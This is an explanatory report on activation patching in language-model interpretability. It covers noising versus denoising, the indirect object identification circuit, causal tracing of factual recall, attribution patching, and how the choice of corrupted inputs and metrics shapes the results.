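# Activation patching: how the choice of counterfactual inputs and distributed representations limit what it can localise

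## What activation patching does and what it measures

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part has a causal influence on it. The method, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms people can understand. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about the errors the method can produce, calls it a primary tool of the field.

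Most of the evidence on how well patching works comes from small language models, especially GPT-2, a 2019 family whose "small" version has 117 million parameters. These findings may not carry over to much larger models.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

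Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next, and much patching work relies on its account. Every token position has a residual stream, which starts as the embedding and does no processing of its own. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

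Attention heads move information between positions. A head operating at the last word of a sentence can put a large weight on an earlier word, or "attend to" it, and add something computed from that word's stream to the last word's stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron computes a single number from the stream with a nonlinear function. In this report, a component is a head, an MLP layer or a neuron, each of which is a named part of the model that an experimenter can patch alone.

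Patching is convenient because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can swap one term in the sum and leave the others unchanged. Addition also lets the stream carry earlier information past the patched component, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Three runs and one number

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". This is the clean prompt, the input on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt, or counterfactual input, is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

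1. In the clean run, the experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations of the components of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation of one chosen component with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then computes as usual.

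If patching a component moves the output towards "Paris" even though the prompt names the Colosseum, the component carries information that distinguishes the two answers. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each component of interest, such as each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and plots the effects as a map of the model.

Ablation, an older and cruder experiment, sets a component's activation to zero and measures how much the output worsens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on a sentence about the Colosseum reflect many facts at once: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Zeroing a component can worsen the output by removing any of this information. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it preserves the information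 that both are English sentences about a landmark's location.

The size of the effect still needs a scale. Both papers favour the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the alternative, here "Paris" minus "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run, and 1 after patching a certain head, the effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5, so patching that head alone closes half the gap between the runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference for "Paris". Components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer can score below 0.

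Logit difference has two advantages. It doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all city names equally, so such a component doesn't show up in the patching results. Components also add their outputs together, so one component can shift the logit difference by a fixed amount regardless of the others. Probability is less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

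However, the logit difference can rise even when the patch does nothing to promote the correct answer. Suppose, in the invented example, that the corrupted run gave "Paris" a logit of 11 and "Rome" 14, and that the patch left "Paris" at 11 and lowered "Rome" to 10. The effect is still 0.5, but the patch may simply have broken whatever produced "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the individual logits as well.

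### Denoising and noising

The procedure above is called denoising. The experimenter patches a clean activation into the corrupted run to test which activations suffice to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter patches a corrupted activation into the clean run to test which activations the model needs to keep the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models (models that score answers), pairs its noising mode with necessity and its denoising mode with sufficiency. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the present default for ranking components.

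Neither of these experiments is simply the reverse of the other, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In it, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is a pair of random words.

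Noising identifies every component, because corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding removes the "Prize" prediction. Denoising a single component identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing, so the neuron stays inactive. Restoring the neuron's own activation brings back "Prize", because that activation was computed with both words present. Denoising a late component can therefore restore a behaviour in full without revealing anything about the earlier steps that normally lead to it.

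The pattern reverses if two components can each produce the behaviour without the other. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one changes nothing, because the other still receives clean input. "No effect" therefore means something different in each direction, so a reader has to know which direction the experimenter used.

### The indirect object task

Much of the research on patching uses one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The sentence has three name positions, labelled S1 for the first mention of the subject (John), IO for the indirect object (Mary), and S2 for the second mention of the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose the task for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple rule solves it: find the names,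 discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries it out. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement in which the patched activation reaches only selected later components instead of everything downstream. Their comparison inputs replaced the three name slots with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated; this is the ABC corruption. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven groups:

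- Previous token heads copy information about S1 to the token right after it.
- Duplicate token heads, at S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name has already occurred.
- Induction heads, also at S2, produce the same signal by another route, through the information that the previous token heads placed after S1.
- S-inhibition heads, at the last token, attend to S2 and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject.
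- Name mover heads, at the last token, attend to the indirect object and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads do the reverse, lowering the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads take over the name movers' work when an experimenter knocks the name movers out.

This circuit contains only attention heads because Wang and colleagues patched only attention heads, so the list above omits whatever the MLP layers contribute. They briefly checked those layers by knocking them out. The model stayed good at the task when they knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out all of them together.

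### Where the method comes from

The idea behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. The resulting change is the natural indirect effect.

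An experimenter can run the same neural network on both inputs, as often as necessary, and copy an activation from one run into the other. Doctors cannot run the equivalent experiment, because they cannot observe the same patient both on and off a drug at the same time.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this to language models. Other researchers had already altered the hidden states of such models to see what would happen, but mediation analysis was, in their account, unexplored for deep language models. Their subject was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example put 22.4% on "she" and 3.1% on "he", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio was about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the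 value it takes for "man", and recorded how far the ratio moved. For the direct effect they changed the word and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. (The vocabulary has since shifted: Vaidvanathan and colleagues reserve "natural indirect effect" for what noising measures, which is not Pearl's definition.)

The results suggested that bias might be localised. On Winobias, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144, and the heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers. For neurons, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Vig and colleagues tested neurons on sentences about professions and heads on pronoun sentences, so the difference in location could come from the sentences, the units, or both.

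### Information without a single address

Ten heads out of 144 is about the best case for a method that assigns effects to components. A much worse case is a distributed representation, where the model encodes a variable in a joint pattern over many neurons or components and no single one carries it. Suppose a hundred neurons each have a slightly higher activation for Paris than for Rome, and later layers respond to the total. Patching one neuron shifts the total by a hundredth of the gap. Patching each neuron separately would therefore show a hundred negligible effects, although together the neurons determine the answer.

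There are reasons to expect distributed variables in transformers. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate all the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour, so nothing about the stream itself favours storing a variable along a single axis. Neurons' outputs also have to share dimensions, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An experimenter who suspects a distributed variable can patch a direction, which is a fixed combination of many neurons or stream dimensions, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

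Every patching experiment involves choosing which inputs to compare and which unit to patch. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation picks out the parts that deal with the language. The unit can be the whole residual stream at some layer and position, an MLP layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction.

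Researchers disagree about what a patching result shows. The most optimistic view is that patching one component at a time can trace a behaviour to the parts that produce it. A more cautious view is that the result describes the contrast between two particular inputs and might not hold for another contrast. Others worry mainly about redundancy, because a component can matter and still show no effect if other components can compensate for it. Some think heads and neurons are the wrong units and that experimenters should patch directions instead.

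## The case for tracing a behaviour to particular components

The optimistic view of patching holds that, for some behaviours, a small share of a model's components produces most of the behaviour, and that patching components one at a time will find them. The usual examples are the ten heads that Vig and colleagues found for gender bias and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, in each case out of 144. The view can hold even if only some behaviours are like this, provided there is a way to tell which ones.

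Ablation can test whether the components found by patching are responsible for the behaviour. The experimenter can disable them and see whether the behaviour disappears, or disable everything else and see whether it survives. Researchers test a proposed circuit for faithfulness (whether it produces the behaviour without the rest of the model), completeness (whether it leaves out parts that could do the same job, so that removing the circuit changes little) and minimality (whether every part of it contributes). They often put faithfulness on the same scale as the normalised patching effect, so that 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference. These tests don't depend on how the experimenter found the circuit, so even a crude search can lead to a well-supported claim.

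### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known attempt to locate something by patching concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, retrieves facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They used denoising, which they called causal tracing, on 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. (Later researchers have criticised this choice because the model was not trained on such inputs.) They then restored clean activations and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

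The noise cut that probability from 27% to about 8.5%, a loss Meng and colleagues report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the late layers at the prompt's last token recovered much of it, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss. Because the stream is a running sum of component outputs, this recovery can't be attributed to any one component. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention outputs separately at the same token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

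Meng and colleagues also tested which route the information takes. They again restored the clean stream at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast. Clean information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before the model can use it, and above those layers the stream already holds what the model needs. This is better evidence for the role of the MLP layers than the 6.6 points, because it rules out routes that bypass them.

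The resulting hypothesis is that middle MLP layers look up properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the last token. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) gave similar traces. Averaging hides some variation between individual facts. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

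### Windows of layers

The 6.6 points are the effect of restoring ten adjacent MLP layers together. Meng and colleagues used these windows because restoring the output of a single MLP layer mostly had a negligible effect, and they plotted each result at the middle of its window. They took the weak single-layer effects as a sign that information accumulates across layers, and they conjectured that the model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. Their claim was therefore about a range of layers, although the plot's peak at layer 17 is easy to misread as the location of the fact.

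Zhang and Nanda measured how much the window itself adds to the effect. Keeping the original noise and probability metric, they patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers at the subject's last token, then patched the same layers one at a time and summed the effects. The joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed ones, whereas the two would match if each layer contributed a fixed amount. With other metrics and corruptions, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. Single-layer patching showed a weak peak around layer 15.

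Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the gap. When an experimenter restores only one layer, its neighbours still receive corrupted information and add corrupted outputs to the residual stream. Restoring the whole window prevents this. The layers may also produce some effects together, such as a large boost to the right answer, that no single layer can produce alone.

The probability scale can produce a gap even if the layers don't interact. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the noise leaves the right one 4 logits behind, at a probability of 1.8%, and restoring each of five layers adds 1 logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 4.7%, a gain of about 3 points, so the five separate gains add up to about 15. Restoring all five puts the right answer 1 logit ahead, at 73%, a gain of 71 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared with other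 measures, but it makes the original plots harder to interpret.

Patching a window of layers also makes the location less precise. A ten-layer window shows an effect whenever it includes an important layer, so if a single layer produced the whole effect, windows centred on ten different layers would show it in full, and the plot would have a flat top. If ten neighbouring layers contributed equally, the plot would peak at the middle of the group, even though the layer there contributed no more than the others. A peak in a window plot may therefore come from several layers contributing together rather than from one important layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first, and using windows only if the individual effects seem small. For factual recall, the evidence supports a region (middle MLP layers at the subject's last token) much better than it supports any particular layer.

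### Finding the IOI heads again

The IOI circuit is better evidence that a behaviour can be traced to particular components, because single heads have effects large enough to measure. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used requires a lot of manual inspection, so Zhang and Nanda tried a simpler search. They patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

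Every head the search flagged was already in the published circuit. When one name was swapped for another and logit difference was the metric, the search flagged three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers.

So the errors were all omissions. This supports using patching to nominate components but not to list all of them, and Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding a full circuit takes both path patching and manual inspection. The choice of corrupted prompt accounts for some of the omissions, since nearly all their variants found the three name movers once they changed different names. The lack of false positives is weaker evidence than it seems, because both searches patched the same model on the same task, and a head that produces a false positive under one kind of patching could also produce one under the other.

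### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component and each prompt. That is affordable for 144 heads, but a large model has more than a million neurons. Many recent results therefore rely on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from a gradient. The gradient of the output score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all activations at once. The estimate for a denoising patch is

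$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the component's activation, $M$ is the score (the logit difference, say), and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. For a head, $a$ is a vector and the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts are enough to score every component.

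A component scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and can influence the output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key", but only those whose activation also affects the choice of verb score highly.

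The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a neuron's clean activation is 4 units above its corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect is then 2, but if the output stops changing after the first 2 units, an exact patch would give only 1. The estimate can also be far too low, for example when a later neuron stays inactive until the change is large enough to switch it on. A variant with integrated gradients reduces both errors by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses this variant to score connections between components instead of the components.

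*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The task is to complete an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA followed by B, with words in place of the letters. The estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150. The full rankings correlated at only 0.60. The first correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, while the second gives equal weight to the thousands that do very little. Attribution patching was therefore reliable for picking out the main heads but not for ordering the rest. The check covers only heads, in one model on one task, and the approximation could be worse for neurons or connections.

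### Removing what patching selected

Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in order of their patching scores by setting their outputs to zero. On a multiple-choice version of the pattern task, removing the top 125 heads, 2.4% of the total, reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. They repeated the experiment in 16 more models. In all 17, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, ranked removal lowered accuracy more than random removal did. The average gap was widest, at 42.6 percentage points, when an eighth of the heads were removed. As a second control, they removed heads chosen because their outputs resembled recordings of human brain activity. On average, this never lowered accuracy by more than 12.8 points beyond random removal.

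This is strong evidence, from models much larger than GPT-2, that the selected heads matter. It is weaker evidence about what they do, because zeroing is so crude that some of these heads could be necessary for giving any answer in this format and have nothing to do with recognising patterns.

Punzo and colleagues use a narrower contrast in their animacy experiments. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing or an event. The score is the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus that of about 450 nouns for inanimate things. After ranking the connections in four models, they removed the top 20 by replacing each connection's value with its value from the corrupted run.

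As controls, they removed other sets of 20 connections from ranks 21 to 200, some in consecutive bands and 100 drawn at random. The control figures below are for the most damaging set of each kind. The last column gives the number of connections in the smallest tested circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 by itself.

| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the worst control band | Without the worst random draw | Connections needed for 0.85 |
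|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 | 1,342 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 | 16,806 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 | 12,017 |

Removing 20 connections almost eliminates the behaviour, and removing any other comparable set has a much smaller effect. But the behaviour is much less localised than this result alone suggests, because the last column shows that in GPT-2 small it takes 67 times as many connections to produce the behaviour as to destroy it.

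One likely reason is that some of the 20 connections are bottlenecks. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring, yet that layer contributed little directly to the choice between people and things. The two kinds of verb already differed before any layer had processed them. Cutting the early connections may keep information about the verb from reaching the rest of the model, in which case the behaviour would fail no matter where the model worked out what the verb implied. Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup circuit after removing the 20 connections and found none of any strength. A bottleneck would explain that too, since no backup could work without information about the verb.

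The circuits also did not capture animacy in general. GPT-2's circuit performed well on a different set of sentences, but when both the sentences and the candidate answers changed, its accuracy was 5%, against 86% for the whole model. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for animacy-sensitive behaviour rather than the circuit for animacy.

Han and colleagues tested selectivity on a larger scale, with six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to choose the top 0.1% of MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from that task's alternative prompt. Testing on a different task matters because neurons chosen for their effect on one set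 of problems would be expected to affect those problems again.

Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Neurons chosen for language tasks were the most selective, with accuracy falling by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

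Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary and kinds of answer, so a neuron that merely promotes number words could look like an arithmetic neuron. Han and colleagues partly address this with results from GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Similarity in meaning between prompts also didn't fully account for which tasks shared neurons.

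This is a weaker kind of localisation than a 26-head circuit. The neurons number in the thousands and spread over many middle and late layers, and two tasks in the same domain shared on average only 12.9% of their combined top neurons. The drop in performance also depends heavily on the replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, performance on other formal tasks fell by 32.9 points when the formal reasoning neurons received values from the alternative prompt, but by 8.0 points when they received their average values and 6.2 when they were set to zero. Values from the alternative prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer, while the other two methods only remove information. The model still solved most of the problems under those two methods.

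## The case that a patching result describes a comparison between two inputs

Han and colleagues found that the same formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B appeared four to five times as important when their activations were replaced with values from an alternative prompt as when they were replaced with averages or zeros. On the more cautious view of patching, this difference is expected, because a patch changes a component's activation from its value on one input to its value on another. The measured effect therefore depends on the pair of inputs as much as on the component.

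The argument is short enough to write down. Let $F(x', a)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on the corrupted prompt $x'$ with one component's activation set to $a$, and let $a(x)$ be the value that component takes on the clean prompt $x$. Before normalisation, the effect of a denoising patch is

$$F(x', a(x)) - F(x', a(x'))$$

If the component has the same activation on both prompts, the two terms are identical and the effect is zero, however much the rest of the model depends on that activation. Noising swaps the roles of the prompts and also gives zero in this case.

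Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find a component that detects that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because such a component does the same thing in both runs, even though removing it might make the model answer incorrectly.

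*How to think about activation patching* explains that a closely matched pair of prompts is meant to hold the shared circuits constant. Holding them constant makes a null result ambiguous, because the component may play no role on either prompt or the same role on both. A positive result shows that the activation differs between the prompts and that something downstream uses the difference. If the prompts differ in several ways, it doesn't show which difference is responsible.

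Replacing a head's output with an average can also fail to remove information that the averaged inputs share with the original input. Wang and colleagues knocked out heads this way, averaging over ABC sentences, in which no name repeats. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

### One sentence under three corruptions

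The IOI sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" illustrates how much a patching result depends on the pair of inputs. The table compares three ways to corrupt this sentence. The last two columns show which groups of heads could have an effect, as inferred from the published circuit without its backup name movers.

| Corruption | The three names | What changes | What stays the same | Denoising can reveal | Noising can reveal |
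|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 replaced by IO | John, Mary, Mary | Which name repeats, and the position of its first mention | The first two names, and the fact that a name repeats | All groups except previous token heads | All groups except previous token heads |
| S1 and IO replaced by random names | Alice, Bob, John | The first two names, and no name repeats | The third name | Name movers and negative name movers | All groups |
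| ABC | Alice, Bob, Carol | All three names, and no name repeats | Only the words around the names | Name movers and negative name movers | All groups |

The first row contains an exact case of the zero-difference argument. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations at one token can't depend on later ones. If only S2 changes, every activation before S2 is identical in the two runs. The previous token heads do their part of the task at the word after S1, which comes before S2, so patching them there changes nothing, even though the induction heads depend on their output.

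The direction of patching matters in the other two rows. The clean output of the S-inhibition heads steers the name movers' attention away from John and the first name slot. Restoring that output in the run with Alice, Bob and John can shift their attention from Alice to Bob, but they can't copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain the name, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should barely move. Restoring a name mover's own output does change the logit difference, because that output already carries the name. Noising the S-inhibition heads gives the opposite result. Their output from the corrupted run lacks the information that John is the repeated name, so when it is patched into the clean run, the name movers can't distinguish John from Mary. Wang and colleagues patched in this direction, which helps explain how they could reach every group with ABC sentences.

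Zhang and Nanda tested the first two corruptions by denoising each head of GPT-2 small, using three metrics and two ways of corrupting the chosen tokens. When they corrupted S2, they found two or three of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the six combinations, but at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted S1 and IO instead, they found all three name movers with five combinations and one with the sixth, but no S-inhibition heads with any of them.

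The circuit predicts the second result. The first needs further explanation, because the name movers' outputs do differ when S2 changes. Zhang and Nanda's search flagged only heads that stood out from the average. An S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, so a single name mover probably stands out less.

### The same heads with different replacement sentences

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the clean sentences and the patched heads fixed and varied only the source of the replacement activations. They suspected that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. To separate them, they patched the outputs of all four heads together from sentences that altered one signal or both.

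| Names in the sentence supplying the activations | Repeated name | Position of its first mention | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (unchanged) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| Mary, John, John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

Changing the names lowers the logit difference by 1.1, changing the positions lowers it by 4.5, and changing both lowers it by 6.7. In the third row, the replacement sentence has the same correct answer as the clean one, "Mary", but after the patch the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Across six such datasets, the formula $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$ predicted the logit difference after patching with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original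 position and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or the inverted name.

The contrast is larger for the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement sentences had a different repeated name in the same position, the figure was under 8%. An experimenter who changed only the names would have had good reason to dismiss these heads.

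Two multiple-choice experiments might differ in the same way. *When Models Decide and When They Bind (2026)* argues that the counterfactual essentially defines the task, so it uses two kinds, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content. *MIB (2025)*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes nearly the same point and fixes the counterfactual for every input, so that different methods are at least tested on the same comparison.

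### Gaussian noise or a normal prompt

Adding noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did, is called Gaussian noise corruption. The main alternative, token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones so the prompt stays normal. To compare the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers. One pair was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They patched windows of MLP layers at the subject's last token.

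Gaussian noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hard to see with token replacement, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Some of the gap between the two curves could arise because each accurately measures a different comparison. Noise hides nearly everything about the subject, including the fact that Honus Wagner is a sportsman. Replacing his name with Don Shula's keeps the subject a sportsman, so any layer that supplies this fact has a similar activation in both runs and doesn't show up in the result.

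Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise causes a more serious problem by putting the model in a state that never occurred in training and disturbing the mechanism under study. They looked for signs of this in the IOI circuit by adding noise to S2. On 500 clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the attention was split between the indirect object (0.26) and S1 (0.21).

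The split alone isn't strong evidence of damage, because even an undamaged model should be split between the two names if it has no information from S2 about which one repeats. Stronger evidence comes from the next experiment, in which Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. This brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 under token replacement, slightly more than a full recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise. Since the name movers still did not behave normally after this input was restored, the noise was probably reaching them by other routes.

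Wang and colleagues had found that one head in the first layer helps with the task by attending from S2 back to S1. Under noise, that attention largely disappeared, and the head appeared harmful on two of the three metrics. Token replacement produced neither result.

The results were also less clear on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With logit difference as the metric, token replacement identified five heads, four of which earlier studies had found by more sophisticated methods. Noise identified eight, and only three heads were on both lists. But in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, two heads at the last token were identified with both corruptions and all three metrics.

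Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and decline to claim that noise results are illusory or inflated. Their caution is reasonable because noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they patched single MLP layers in GPT-J on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. The factual recall result therefore doesn't support a general rule that noise exaggerates peaks, and a correction factor for older noise experiments would be hard to justify. Results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the correct answer without any patch.

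### Harmful heads and the floor at zero

The corruption also limits what a metric can detect. Restoring a harmful head, such as a negative name mover, should make the correct answer less likely. But if the corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to almost zero, restoring the head can barely lower it further.

Zhang and Nanda saw this with one of the two negative name movers. After they replaced S2 with IO, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was a fall of 0.027. This head lowered the probability by 0.022, so the probability metric missed it, although logit difference detected it. With Gaussian noise, the answer's probability was 0.13 and could fall further, and the probability metric detected the head. Under ABC corruption, the answer's probability was 0.0005, and the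 metric missed both negative name movers. Logit difference still detected them, because a logit has no lower bound.

A small baseline can also distort results in the opposite direction. An earlier study of arithmetic divided the change in the answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda found that this divisor was usually tiny under token replacement, which magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

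In factual recall, the metric affected which of the subject's tokens seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at every token, then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

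With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last token of the subject therefore depends partly on their use of probability as the metric.

### When the patch removes what the experimenter wants to study

Sometimes no choice of metric helps, because the process of interest doesn't occur in the clean run. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied how models handle contradictory examples. In one task, the prompt contains sums with the operator hidden, such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model has to infer the operator and apply it to a new pair of numbers. They corrupted a single example so that it followed a different operator.

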